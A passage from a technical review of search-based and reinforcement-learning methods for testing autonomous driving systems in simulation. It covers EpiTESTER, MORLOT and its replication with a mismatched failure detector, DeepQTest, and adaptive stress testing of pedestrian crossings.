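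On the four-lane route, both versions of EpiTESTER caused collisions in nearly every execution, but the car usually completed less of its route with the learned probabilities. The A12 for route completion was 0.291. Only the driving score, which is partly made up of route completion, showed a similarly large difference between the two versions. The equal-probability version caused more collisions with pedestrians, while most collisions under the learned probabilities were with other vehicles. Hitting a pedestrian carries a heavier penalty, so the equal-probability version had the better infraction score.

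So the learned probabilities may have changed which failure the search found. A developer would want to know about both failures, but comparing only the best scenario from each search cannot show which method finds more kinds of failure.

### The cost of the training data

Each search was limited to 1,000 evaluations, not counting the roughly 25,000 simulations that produced the training data. A single search with EpiTESTER therefore requires about 26,000 simulations, compared with 1,000 for the equal-probability version. At five minutes per simulation, that is about 90 days of computing instead of three and a half. Running simulations in parallel would shorten both times but leave the ratio unchanged.

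The network is reusable, so it is fairer to divide its training simulations among several searches. Across EpiTESTER's 40 searches in this experiment, training adds 625 simulations to each, for a total of 1,625 per search. Getting that addition below a tenth of the search budget would take more than 250 searches. Reuse is also limited because the network was trained on how close InterFuser came to other road users, and an updated or different driving system might get into trouble in other situations. A developer who tests a new version every week may have to collect new training data repeatedly or accept probabilities learned from an older version.

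The equal-probability search could put the same simulations to other uses. On the two-lane route its final scenarios caused a collision in about 58% of executions, against 73% for EpiTESTER. If scenarios either always or never cause a collision, two independent equal-probability searches would produce at least one reliable collision scenario with probability

1 − (1 − 0.58)² = 0.82

That takes 2,000 evaluations, plus a few reruns to see which scenario works. This is only slightly more than the 1,625 evaluations EpiTESTER needs, even when its training is spread over 40 searches. If every final scenario instead causes a collision 58% of the time, the second search gains nothing. The truth is probably in between, but the experiment didn't include the extra runs of the equal-probability search.

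The training data are also a very large random test. By the formula for rare failures, 25,000 random runs have a 95% chance of including at least one collision even if only 0.012% of random scenarios cause one. A tester who has already completed those runs should check them for collisions before starting a search.

### How often the learned probabilities act

The following estimate of how many decisions the network influences is calculated from the published settings, not counted from the program.

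A position in the middle of the row stays unlocked only if neither it nor either of its neighbours becomes the centre of a locked stretch. It is therefore locked with probability

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

The two positions at the ends have one neighbour each, so for them the probability is

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

On average, about 4.6 of the ten positions are locked (8 × 0.488 + 2 × 0.36). Each locked position has a 0.01 chance of reaching the step that uses its silencing probability, so the search uses these probabilities about 0.046 times per scenario, or 46 times in 1,000 evaluations.

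If the program locks a position when either parent's mask covers it, the probabilities rise to 0.738 and 0.590. The average scenario then has 7.1 locked positions, and a search has about 71 decisions. In either version, the network influences a decision roughly once every 14 to 22 scenarios.

The equal-probability search makes the same number of decisions, each with a probability of 0.5, so it would express a parameter about 23 times per search with one mask and about 35 times with two. Whatever the network learns, that number can only range from zero to 46 with one mask, or from zero to 71 with two. By comparison, a search of 1,000 scenarios involves 10,000 parameter values.

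The gain of 7 to 15 points on the two informative routes is therefore rather surprising. Part of it could be due to chance, because there were so few searches. The program could also be applying the learned probabilities more often than its settings imply.

A third explanation, more favourable to EpiTESTER, is that a few changes can matter a great deal in a genetic search. When a new value brings the car closer to a collision, selection copies it into many later scenarios. If crossover only reshuffles the values in the starting population, these changes are also the search's only source of new values. Twenty starting scenarios contain 200 parameter values, and about 30 additions, a few of them good, could change the result. To decide between these explanations, someone could run the released code, record every decision during a search, and compare the outcome with a run at 0.5.

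### Baselines that would isolate the learning

A gain over equal probabilities could have any of several causes, because the learned probabilities differ between parameters, can vary with the scene, and may not average 0.5.

The average silencing probability could matter a lot. Attention weights usually add up to 1, so ten of them average 0.1. If Lu and colleagues use the weights in that form, EpiTESTER silences parameters much less often than the baseline, which uses 0.5, or much more often if the weights are probabilities of expression. A baseline with all ten probabilities set to the network's average would show whether the differences between parameters contribute anything. If it performed as well as EpiTESTER, that would suggest 0.5 was a poor setting. Lu and colleagues took 0.5 from the default of epiGA, the epigenetic genetic algorithm on which EpiTESTER builds, so they had no special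 reason to expect it to be the best constant for this task.

The results also give no direct support for making the probabilities depend on the scene, because EpiTESTER was not compared with a fixed set of unequal probabilities. A fixed set might do just as well if the network gives much the same probabilities on every route. To test this, a tester could average the network's output for each of the ten parameters over many scenes, then run the same search with those averages held fixed. This static sampling would not need to process camera and LiDAR data during the search. Knowing which parameters matter in general would be enough if the fixed set matched EpiTESTER, but if EpiTESTER still did better, that would be evidence for letting the probabilities depend on the scene.

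A simpler version would need no neural network. Each of the 25,000 random scenarios pairs ten parameter values with a minimum distance, so an ordinary regression could estimate how strongly each parameter affects that distance. Those estimates could then set ten fixed probabilities, one for each parameter. Comparing EpiTESTER with this version would show what the transformer adds beyond its training data.

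The main experiment also leaves out random search, so it has no comparison with uniform sampling of the parameter values themselves. Lu and colleagues used random search only in their pilot study, to check that the problem was not trivially easy, which is a reasonable use of a pilot. The most useful comparison would give random search the full number of simulations, 1,625 or 26,000 depending on how often the network will be reused, and rerun its best scenario 30 times, as with the other methods.

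### The journal version and later work

In the version published in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2024, Lu and colleagues use six starting environments instead of four and test a second neural driver, TCP, alongside InterFuser. They keep the equal-probability baseline and add simulated annealing, a search that, like Zhou's, changes one scenario at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one. They describe the results as promising. Testing two drivers gives stronger evidence than testing one, particularly for a method whose training data depend on how a driver behaves.

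Lu, the first author, writes in a CV that the work achieved "up to a 3× improvement in collision detection over baselines", with faster execution. A collision rate above one third cannot be tripled, and in the preprint only the genetic algorithm on the two-lane route had a rate of one third or less. EpiTESTER's rate on that route was about 2.2 times as high. Compared with equal probabilities, EpiTESTER's rate was at most about 1.3 times as high in the preprint. The learned probabilities may therefore have added little, even if EpiTESTER did achieve a threefold gain over some baseline.

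No independent replication of EpiTESTER seems to have appeared by late 2026. Lu's *Research* page, which lists selected publications up to 2026, shows no direct successor, though it does include a newer manuscript on testing driving systems with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites EpiTESTER, but it compares single-objective with multi-objective reinforcement learning. The two were about equally effective in many cases and differed mainly in how the violations came about.

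## Reinforcement learning against random actions: MORLOT and its replication

EpiTESTER and the earlier samplers fix each scenario before the drive starts, whereas reinforcement learning can change it during the drive. The usual baseline picks an action at random at every step, from the same list the reinforcement learner uses.

### DeepCollision's unrealistic crashes

*Learning Configurations of Operating Environment of Autonomous Vehicles to Maximize their Collisions* (2022) introduced DeepCollision, which used a deep Q-network to make a vehicle driven by Baidu's Apollo software crash. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the values ordinary Q-learning keeps in a table. DeepCollision's reward was the probability of a collision. Its four trained models produced significantly more collisions than either random actions or a greedy baseline, which takes the action with the best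 immediate reward.

The project description in Ecosyste.ms' *DeepCollision* lists 52 commands for configuring and reading the scene. The state consists of twelve numbers: seven for the tested car's position, rotation and speed, and one each for rain, fog, road wetness, time of day and the traffic signal. None of them gives the position of another road user, so the program could not respond to where a pedestrian stood.

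Lu, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DeepQTest*, reran one of the four models 20 times on each of four roads and checked its collision scenarios against a set of rules for realism. On the four roads, 19, 13, 2 and 2 scenarios obeyed the rules and 23, 9, 94 and 145 broke them, so nearly nine in ten were unrealistic. In some, noon suddenly turned to night or thick fog suddenly appeared. In others, a truck appeared right beside the car or in the space the car already occupied. The random baseline could presumably make the same impossible changes, so the comparison may have been fair. But a high collision count partly reflected how well the method placed obstacles where the car had no time to react, and such collisions are a poor guide to faults in the car's software.

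DeepQTest, the successor, rules out such changes. New objects must start at least 8 metres from the tested car, or 10 metres for trucks and school buses, and the weather follows records from San Francisco. With a reward based on time to collision, DeepQTest caused a collision in 256 of 320 runs, or 80%. Its effect size (A12) for collisions was 0.784 against random actions and 0.834 against greedy ones. If the baselines' runs also ended at the first collision, these effect sizes imply collision rates of about 23% for random actions and 13% for greedy ones.

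That is a big advantage per run, but it doesn't include the training time. Each model was trained for 40,000 steps of three simulated seconds each, or about 33 hours of driving. If a random run lasts a minute and a half, random testing could complete about 1,300 runs in that time and produce some 300 collisions. Training is worthwhile only if the tester then uses the model for a large number of runs.

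### How MORLOT chooses an action

Ul Haq and colleagues' method, MORLOT, learns within its test budget and tests a car against six requirements at once. The car must keep its lane, reach its destination in time, obey traffic lights, and avoid hitting other vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects such as road signs. Each run begins in sunny weather with another car 10 metres ahead and a pedestrian on a footpath 20 metres away.

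At every step, MORLOT observes 19 state variables. Six give the tested car's position, speed and acceleration (two each), and six give the same for the car in front. Four give the pedestrian's direction and speed, and the last three are weather, fog and light.

It then takes one of 17 actions. Sixteen of them slightly increase or decrease one of eight quantities: the leading car's throttle and steering, the pedestrian's speed and two components of the pedestrian's direction, the weather, the fog and the light. The seventeenth does nothing. The steps are small to keep the changes physically possible. For example, steering runs from −1 to 1, and one action moves it by 0.01.

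Each requirement has its own Q-table, with a row for each state and an entry for each action. After an action, MORLOT updates the entry it used in every table:

new entry = old entry + 0.01 × (reward + 0.9 × best entry for the next state − old entry)

The 0.01 is the learning rate, and the 0.9 is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. For most requirements, the reward is one divided by the remaining distance to a violation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward for a violation is 1,000,000.

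Suppose every entry is still zero, and braking the leading car in state B causes a collision. The entry for braking in B rises to 10,000. If MORLOT later reaches state A and takes an action that leads to B, the entry for that action rises by 0.01 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 90, plus a little for the distance. The table now begins to reflect that A can lead to a collision. This information spreads backwards one step at a time, and only through states that MORLOT revisits.

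The best action for hitting the pedestrian may differ from the best one for forcing the car out of its lane, so MORLOT has to choose which of its six tables to use at each step. It uses the table for whichever requirement earned the highest reward at the previous step, among those it has not yet violated. If the last rewards were 12 for the car in front, 7 for a road sign and 1 for the lane, it takes the action with the highest entry in the table for the car in front. Once it has caused that collision, it chooses only among the remaining requirements.

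The share of actions that MORLOT chooses at random falls from 100% to 10% over the first 48 minutes of a four-hour budget and then stays at 10%.

### The original result

Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser, a neural driving system that combines camera images with LiDAR data, in the CARLA simulator on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. On each route, they ran MORLOT, random search and two genetic searches (MOSA and FITEST) ten times each, for four hours per run.

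MORLOT found violations of an average of 3.1, 2.9 and 2.4 of the six requirements on the three routes, compared with 1.6, 1.7 and 0.9 for random search. The effect sizes were 0.91, 0.99 and 0.94, so MORLOT almost always did better than random search. The two genetic searches did no better than random search, and often did worse. They had little time to evolve scenarios. At the reported average of five minutes per simulation, four hours is enough for about 48 simulations, or eight generations of six scenarios.

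Much of MORLOT's lead came from collisions with the car in front. It caused at least one such collision in 22 of its 30 attempts, while the other three methods caused none in their 90 attempts. Only MORLOT made the tested car break a traffic rule, which happened in eight attempts. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the leading car well enough to produce these two kinds of violation.

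Another possible explanation for so many zeros was that collisions had occurred but had not been recorded, which would look the same in a results table as no collisions.

### One setting, two failure detectors

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment with the published code. They used the same TransFuser models, three routes and four-hour budget, but ran each method 20 times per route instead of ten. Before starting, they confirmed that TransFuser drove all three routes without a violation when the surroundings were not altered.

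They found that the code has a setting named "RL", which the instructions did not originally mention. It controls how the program detects failures. When the setting is false, the random baseline uses the simulator's own sensors for collisions and lane departures. When it is true, which was the default, the random baseline uses only calculated distances, and two objects count as having collided only if the distance between them is zero or less.

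In most of the collisions that the sensors detected, the calculated distance came close to zero without reaching it. If two bumpers touched while the calculated distance was still 5 centimetres, for example, the random baseline would get no credit. MORLOT also ran with the setting at true, but its code forced the distance to the threshold whenever a sensor detected a violation, so it would have got credit for the same crash.

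Giamattei and colleagues therefore ran the random baseline both ways. The table gives the average number of violations in a four-hour attempt.

| | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All requirements** | | | |
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random, with sensors | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |
| Random, distances only | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |
| **Collisions with the car in front** | | | |
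| MORLOT | 1.40 | 9.60 | 0.60 |
| Random, with sensors | 1.50 | 9.20 | 0.45 |
| Random, distances only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Collisions with the pedestrian** | | | |
| MORLOT | 3.80 | 0.85 | 3.05 |
| Random, with sensors | 3.85 | 1.25 | 3.10 |
| Random, distances only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Against the handicapped baseline, MORLOT appears to find 3.6, 3.0 and 5.0 times as many violations. With equal detection, the ratios are 0.99, 1.07 and 1.03. On the right turn, random actions made the car break a traffic rule 1.20 times per attempt, compared with 1.25 for MORLOT and none for the handicapped baseline. Random actions can produce both of the violations that had seemed to need MORLOT's control.

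The number of different requirements violated shows the same pattern. MORLOT and the random baseline with sensors each violated two to four of the six requirements in every attempt, with no significant difference on any route (p-values 1.00, 0.86 and 1.00). Both violated significantly more than the baseline that used distances only. MORLOT was not faster than random actions either. Its average coverage over time was mostly slightly lower on the straight road and the left turn, and slightly higher on the right turn.

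A lack of significance alone would not prove the methods equal, since 20 attempts could miss a small difference. But the averages are also nearly identical. Summed over the three routes, MORLOT found 4% more violations than random actions did, an advantage that would hardly justify the work of building the learner.

The replication reproduced the original measurements, but those measurements used a different failure detector for each method. MORLOT did about as well as Ul Haq and colleagues had reported, and so did random search when it used distances only.

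### How unequal detection creates an advantage

The effect on a comparison is simple to calculate:

apparent gain = real gain / share of the baseline's failures that its detector catches

On the straight road, the distance rule recorded 1.70 violations per attempt and the sensors recorded 6.20, so the rule caught 27% as many. Dividing the real gain of 0.99 by 0.27 gives an apparent gain of 3.6. The share was 36% on the left turn and 21% on the right turn. A learner that had learned nothing would therefore have looked three to five times as good as random sampling.

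More repetitions would not have exposed the problem, because repetition reduces the effect of chance, whereas this error biases every run in the same direction. Extra runs would only have made the false advantage more statistically significant. A better simulator or a stronger driver would not have helped either.

The error also affected some requirements more than others. On the left turn, random actions produced 4.90 lane departures per attempt under both settings, but 9.20 collisions with the car in front under one setting and none under the other. The zeros are easy to see in a breakdown by type of violation, but not in an overall total.

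A tester can check this directly by saving every run from every method and applying the same failure detector to all of them. If full runs take too much space to store, the tester can replay, with the sensors on, a sample of the baseline runs that were recorded as safe. On the straight road, about three quarters of the random baseline's violations had gone unrecorded, so even a small sample of close approaches would probably have included some of them.

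### A table full of new states

In the replication, MORLOT did no better than random actions, even though it is designed to learn. Giamattei and colleagues traced the first reason to its Q-table.

Tabular Q-learning needs the same states to recur. Ul Haq and colleagues describe dividing the road into a ten-by-ten grid and rounding speeds and accelerations to one decimal place. However, Giamattei and colleagues found that the published code represented each state as a string joining the 19 values without rounding. Speeds of 8.31 and 8.32 therefore belonged to different rows of the table, even if everything else was the same.

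They tracked the table's size in three further attempts on each route. It grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, so nearly every step led to a state the program had not encountered before. The row for a new state contains no experience and gives no basis for preferring one action to another. MORLOT was supposed to base 90% of its choices on experience after the first 48 minutes, but it had hardly any experience that applied.

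In the worked example, the value of causing a collision spread from state B back to state A because MORLOT returned to B. If it never returns, the 10,000 stays in a table row that MORLOT never uses again. MORLOT was designed to be state-dependent but came close to random sampling in practice, which fits the two methods' nearly identical results.

Rounding would have helped, but perhaps not enough. In steps of 2.5, there are 41 possible values for the weather, 41 for the fog and 61 for the light. With 100 grid cells for the tested car, that makes more than ten million combinations, before counting speeds or the positions of other road users. Four hours allow at most about 120,000 steps (48 runs of up to 2,500). Runs start from the same conditions and drift away slowly, so they would revisit some states much more often than if every combination were equally likely. Even so, a table is poorly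 suited to 19 variables and 48 runs.

The choice of variables made matters worse because the tested car's position was an absolute location on the road. Two situations with the same gap, speeds and weather counted as different if one occurred 50 metres further along. MORLOT would have had to relearn at each new place what it had learned about braking in front of the car.

Ul Haq and colleagues had considered the risk of dividing the states badly. They argued that a bad division could only weaken MORLOT, since the other methods did not use states, and so could not undermine the finding that MORLOT was better. They were right about the direction of the effect, but this did not protect the finding, because MORLOT's apparent advantage came from the detector.

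### Rewards that pointed the wrong way

The second reason for MORLOT's poor performance was how it chose between its tables. It soon violated the easy requirements, such as those on hitting the car in front and the pedestrian on the straight road, and stopped considering them. Of the remaining requirements, the one on fixed objects then had the highest average reward, at 6.8, compared with 1.7 for leaving the lane and 0.8 for missing the destination.

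But a high reward did not mean the car was about to hit something. No method in either experiment made the car hit a fixed object, which Ul Haq and colleagues attribute mainly to the objects' distance from the road. Because MORLOT treated the requirement with the highest reward as the one closest to violation, it spent much of its remaining time trying to cause a collision that never happened.

Two other rewards, for missing the destination and for breaking a traffic rule, gave little useful guidance. The destination reward was highest at the start, when the car was furthest away, and usually fell in the same way as the car drove on, whatever MORLOT did. MORLOT therefore could not learn from it which actions were delaying the car. The traffic-rule reward was zero until the car broke a rule.

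These faults probably did little harm to MORLOT's performance while its tables were nearly empty, since choosing the wrong table hardly matters when none of them holds useful experience. They would matter once the tables held useful experience, so fixing only the states or only the rewards might have left a learner that was still no better than random.

### A deep Q-network on the same routes

Giamattei and colleagues tested this in an extension that removed the choice between requirements. The only goal was a collision between the tested car and the car in front. They compared ordinary Q-learning, a deep Q-network and random actions, all with the sensors on, and gave each method another 20 four-hour attempts per route. A run ended when the two cars collided or the tested car overtook the other one.

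Ordinary Q-learning was still indistinguishable from random actions on all three routes. It does not involve the misleading choice between tables, so the problem with the states alone was enough to prevent useful learning.

A deep Q-network takes the 19 numbers as input and estimates a value for each action. Similar inputs usually give similar estimates, so the network can learn without visiting the same state twice. For example, what it learns at 8.31 metres per second affects its choice at 8.32. It also stores past steps and trains on random batches of them, so it can use one rare collision many times.

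On the straight road and the right turn, the deep Q-network caused about twice as many collisions on average as random actions did (p = 0.004 and p = 0.003). On the left turn, it caused significantly fewer (p = 0.002).

The timing suggests that learning was responsible. For roughly the first 50 minutes, while most actions were still random, all three methods found collisions at a similar rate. After that, only the deep Q-network began finding them faster. On the straight road, it found its first collision about an hour earlier, on average, than the other two methods, and it needed less than half the budget to match their final totals. However, the evidence that it found collisions sooner is weaker than the evidence that it found more of them. The area under the curve of collisions over time, which reflects both, did not differ significantly among the methods on the straight road (p = 0.11).

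These figures include training time, unlike DeepQTest's, because the network learned within the same four hours. The doubling is therefore more impressive than it would be for a model trained beforehand.

In the replication, random actions caused 9.20 collisions with the leading car per attempt on the left turn, but only 1.50 on the straight road and 0.45 on the right turn. The network did better than random actions on the two routes where they caused few collisions, and worse on the left turn. It did worse there because of what it had learned to do, since a high baseline can only limit how much a learner improves on it.

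### Steering the other car into obstacles

TransFuser failed in these tests by driving into a leading car that had stopped partly in the lane. Sometimes the leading car had braked to a halt, but more often it had hit an obstacle beside the road and come to rest with its tail in the lane.

On the straight road and the right turn, the deep Q-network learned to steer the leading car into obstacles on the right. The two routes were effectively the same for the tester, because the right turn comes after a long straight stretch and all the collisions happened before the bend. Steering right brought the two cars closer together, which raised the distance reward, and then led to the crash that earned 1,000,000, so both parts of the reward encouraged the same behavior.

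On the left turn, the network steered the leading car back towards the tested car, which shortened the distance between them but rarely caused a collision. It kept getting better at earning the distance reward but found fewer failures than random actions did.

Discounting may explain why the reward of 1,000,000 for a collision did not correct this. If the network used MORLOT's discount factor of 0.9, that reward is worth only 1,000,000 × 0.9^100, or about 27, when the collision is 100 steps ahead. The average distance reward in the MORLOT runs was about 12 per step, and collecting that indefinitely is worth 12 / (1 − 0.9) = 120. On these assumptions, a collision has to be within about 85 steps to be worth more than staying close, and a run can last up to 2,500 steps.

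Random actions happened to have an advantage on the left turn. Only four of the 17 actions affect the leading car's throttle or steering, and opposite actions tend to cancel. In 100 random steps, about 12 change the steering, which typically ends only 0.03 to 0.04 from where it began, so a car under random control goes roughly straight. On this route, the first obstacle stood at the beginning of the curve, directly in line with the starting point, so driving straight was enough to hit it and leave the car's tail in the lane.

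If that obstacle had been elsewhere, random actions might have lost on the left turn too. The network's success on the other two routes likewise depended partly on obstacles that happened to be to the right. Its two wins out of three are therefore a poor estimate of how often a deep Q-network would beat random actions on new roads.

Distance was also an unreliable guide to collisions in these measurements. The network reduced the average distance on both turns but caused more collisions on only one of them. On the straight road, it caused more collisions without reducing the average distance. A tester who judged the three methods by distance would have rated the network's worst route a success and missed its improvement on the straight road.

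Driving software should handle a car stopped half in the lane, so these failures are worth knowing about. Ul Haq and colleagues defend similar behaviour by the leading car as representing an incapacitated driver. But finding twice as many of these collisions may only mean finding the same failure mode twice as often. Unlike the rewards in adaptive stress testing, the reward also did not account for how likely a driver would be to steer into a roadside obstacle.

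### Which conclusions survive

The finding that MORLOT beats random search no longer holds, and neither does the explanation that only a learner could control the leading car well enough. Whether MORLOT beats genetic search is uncertain, because Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun the genetic searches, MOSA and FITEST. Both had also recorded no collisions with the leading car. The distance rule would produce that result, so it may have handicapped them too. They may also have searched poorly regardless of the rule, since they had time for only about eight generations.

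The results still support a narrower claim, that a deep Q-network responding to the driving situation can find one type of collision about twice as often as random actions, with its training included. This evidence comes from one driver, TransFuser, and two routes on one map. On the third route, the same method did worse than random actions.

The replication does not test the results for DeepCollision or DeepQTest, whose designs avoid some of MORLOT's weaknesses. MORLOT made a tiny adjustment at every simulator step, so it needed many similar choices in a row to have any effect, and then had to work out which of them had caused it. The actions in DeepCollision and DeepQTest include whole manoeuvres, such as a lane change or a pedestrian crossing the road, and DeepQTest waits three seconds for each action to take effect. Giamattei and colleagues recommend both changes, as well as measuring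 positions relative to the tested car.

Larger actions also help a random baseline, since a single random choice can then send a pedestrian across the road. DeepQTest's estimated lead of 80% to 23% was over a baseline of this kind, so it is unlikely to come only from small random steps cancelling out. This lead would be difficult to check independently because both systems depend on the LGSVL simulator, whose developers stopped maintaining it in early 2022 and whose cloud servers no longer run.

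### Testing requirements that depend on each other

MORLOT treats its six requirements as separate targets, but a tester may want one scenario that violates several together. For instance, a car might get stuck before its destination and also hit something. A change that makes one of these violations more likely can make the other less likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* compares two ways of handling this, using InterFuser on six roads in CARLA. Both use deep networks, so neither depends on encountering exactly the same state again.

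The single-objective method averages the rewards for all requirements with equal weights and trains a deep Q-network on the result. The multi-objective method, envelope Q-learning, keeps a separate value for each requirement. At the start of every run, it draws new random weights and gives them to the network along with the state.

Suppose one action has a value of 8 for causing a collision and 0 for delaying the car, while another has 4 and 4.5. With equal weights, the averages are 4 and 4.25, so the single-objective method ranks the second action higher. If the multi-objective method draws weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals are 5.6 and 4.15, so it ranks the first higher. Different weights in another run may reverse that order. Changing the weights can therefore lead the method to try both actions, which could explain why it consistently covered a wider range of scenarios.

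The multi-objective method tended to produce more scenarios with violations, while the single-objective method tended to produce more severe ones. The better method depended on the combination of requirements and, to a lesser extent, on the road. A developer looking for many different faults would probably choose the multi-objective method, while one looking for the worst crashes would probably choose the single-objective method. Comparing the two methods does not show that learning outperforms random actions, because both could do worse than random actions.

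## Searching for the most likely failure: adaptive stress testing

The deep Q-network that steered the leading car into roadside obstacles earned the same reward no matter how improbable the steering was. A tester who controls the surroundings can nearly always arrange a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane too late for the tested car to avoid it. Adaptive stress testing, first used on aircraft in 2015, therefore looks for the failure that is most probable under the nominal distribution.

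### A reward for failing in a likely way

At every time step, the tester's program sets the disturbances, which are the quantities that vary randomly in the nominal model, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or the error in a sensor reading. The probability of a whole run is the product of p(x | s) over all its steps, where x is the disturbance and s is the situation at each step. The program searches for the most probable run that ends in failure.

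Reinforcement learning adds rewards up instead of multiplying them, so the reward uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

- at each step before the end: log p(x | s)
- at the end, if the system has failed: a fixed bonus, which can be zero
- at the end, if it has not failed: minus the miss distance, or a large penalty

The miss distance is a graded measure of how close the run came to a failure. A more violent crash earns nothing extra.

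Suppose that in one three-step run, the pedestrian walks normally for two steps, each with probability 0.9, and then a sensor error with probability 0.05 hides the pedestrian from the car. The run has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0405, and the logarithms of the step probabilities add up to −3.2. In another, the pedestrian sprints at the car for all three steps, each with probability 0.01. That run has probability 0.000001, and the logarithms add up to −13.8. Both runs end in a collision, and the program ranks the first higher because it is more likely.

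But an ordinary crossing with no collision would total −0.3, which is better than either, so the penalty for ending without a collision has to outweigh that advantage. In the car experiments, the penalty was 10,000 plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian.

### The 2018 pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to cars in an experiment first presented at a conference in 2018. The system under test was a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 that keeps a car in its lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, so the car stops at the crossing, but it ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would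 exploit it.

The car approached at about 11 metres per second (25 miles per hour). At each step, the program set six disturbances per pedestrian: two components of acceleration, and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. In the nominal model, each disturbance follows a bell curve centred on zero, so the average pedestrian walks straight on at a steady speed. The model does not depend on the car's position, a simplification that Koren and colleagues acknowledge.

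They compared two search methods from three starting positions. Tree search stores its runs as a branching tree. Each branch is a random seed, a number that determines which disturbances the simulator draws at that step. At every branching point, the search picks the seed with the highest value of

average score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried that seed, and c is a constant that the tester chooses. Take c = 10 and N = 100. A seed that averaged −40 over 50 tries gets −37.0, while one that averaged −45 over 5 tries gets −35.4, so the search tries the second again. The added term plays the same role as the uncertainty bonus in Guided Bayesian Optimization. When a run leaves the known part of the tree, the program finishes it with random seeds.

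The other method, deep reinforcement learning, trains a neural network that takes in the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. For each disturbance, the network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the program draws a value. Sampling therefore depends directly on the current state, whereas tree search identifies a situation only by the seeds that led to it.

In the table, a reward closer to zero is better, and a call is one simulated time step. The fourth column gives the tree search's reward after Koren and colleagues set its sensor errors to zero.

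| Start | Tree search, calls | Tree search, reward | Reward without sensor errors | Deep learning, calls | Deep learning, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, 2 m and 5 m away on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

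Deep reinforcement learning got the better reward every time. It needed less than 1% of the calls for the first and third starts but 43% for the second, so Koren and colleagues' report that it needed less than 1% is wrong for the second start.

Even those ratios overstate deep learning's advantage. The tree-search figures are the average number of calls per search over 100 runs, multiplied by 100 to represent the effort needed to be confident of the result. A single tree search took about 4.9 million calls from the first start, 18,500 from the second and 16 million from the third. It therefore reached a collision from the second start with about a fortieth of the calls that deep learning used. The counts also end at different points, at the first collision for tree search and after settling on a solution for deep learning. Deep learning probably did need fewer calls from the first and third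 starts, but by a factor of roughly 6 to 16 rather than several hundred.

### Whether the reward measures likelihood

The 2018 experiment did not use log p(x | s). It used a substitute,

−log(1 + M)

where M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the average, taking all its components together. For a bell curve, the logarithm of the probability falls by M²/2, and the two formulas can rank runs differently.

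Under the substitute, a run with a mild disturbance of M = 1 at each of ten steps scores −6.9, while a run with a single jolt of M = 10 and no other disturbance scores −2.4, so the program favors the jolt. Under the bell curve, the scores are −5 and −50, which makes the jolt more than 10¹⁹ times less likely. A search with the substitute reward may settle on a sudden swerve that is extremely unlikely under the nominal model. The rewards in the table cannot be converted into probabilities, and Koren and colleagues report no others.

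The substitute also penalizes tree search heavily. Tree search left small sensor errors throughout its runs, which Koren and colleagues give as a main reason for its low rewards. For a disturbance of M = 0.1, the substitute deducts 0.095, about 19 times what the bell curve would. From the first start, removing the errors reduces the gap between the methods from 69 points to 9.

A correct formula would still assign a higher likelihood to a run with perfect sensors, because zero is the most likely value of each error. Real sensors are always slightly wrong, so the single most likely failure can differ from a typical one.

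### The missing random baseline

Koren and colleagues compared two adaptive methods. They did not run direct random sampling, which they argue is inefficient because failures are rare.

That argument looks weak for the second start. A pedestrian who keeps walking from there gets hit, which is why deep learning's reward was so close to zero. The single tree search needed about 18,500 steps, and a run lasted at most 100 steps, so it had made at least 185 runs. Random draws decide most of each run early in a tree search, so plain random sampling would probably have found this collision within a few hundred runs too.

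For the other starts, the closest available figure is the failure probability of 0.000059 that Delecki and colleagues give for a similar crossing. At that rate, random sampling would need on average about 17,000 runs, or 1.7 million steps, to find its first collision. Deep learning used 800,000 to 1 million steps. The crossings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that deep learning's advantage in finding any collision at all could have been as small as twofold. Nominal sampling also produces failures in proportion to their probability, so any it found would tend to be likely ones.

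Tree search and random sampling have been compared directly for aircraft. Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They gave both methods the same computing time on 100 encounters between two aircraft. Tree search found near-collisions in a growing share of encounters as the computing time increased, while random sampling found none, even with around 40 minutes. This is good evidence that tree search works where failures are extremely rare, but failures are much easier to find in a car that ignores people on the kerb.

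### Collisions that the car could not avoid

From the first and third starts, the pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for these collisions, which they say give the car's designer nothing to improve. Only the second start exposed a fault with an obvious fix, which was to make the car watch for people beyond the kerb.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, identified two problems with the original reward. The search tended to find unavoidable collisions, and it tended to find the same kind repeatedly. Both problems follow from the objective, which counts any collision as a success. If the most likely collision involves a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, slight variations on it will score nearly as well. The team made one change for each problem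 and tested the changes separately.

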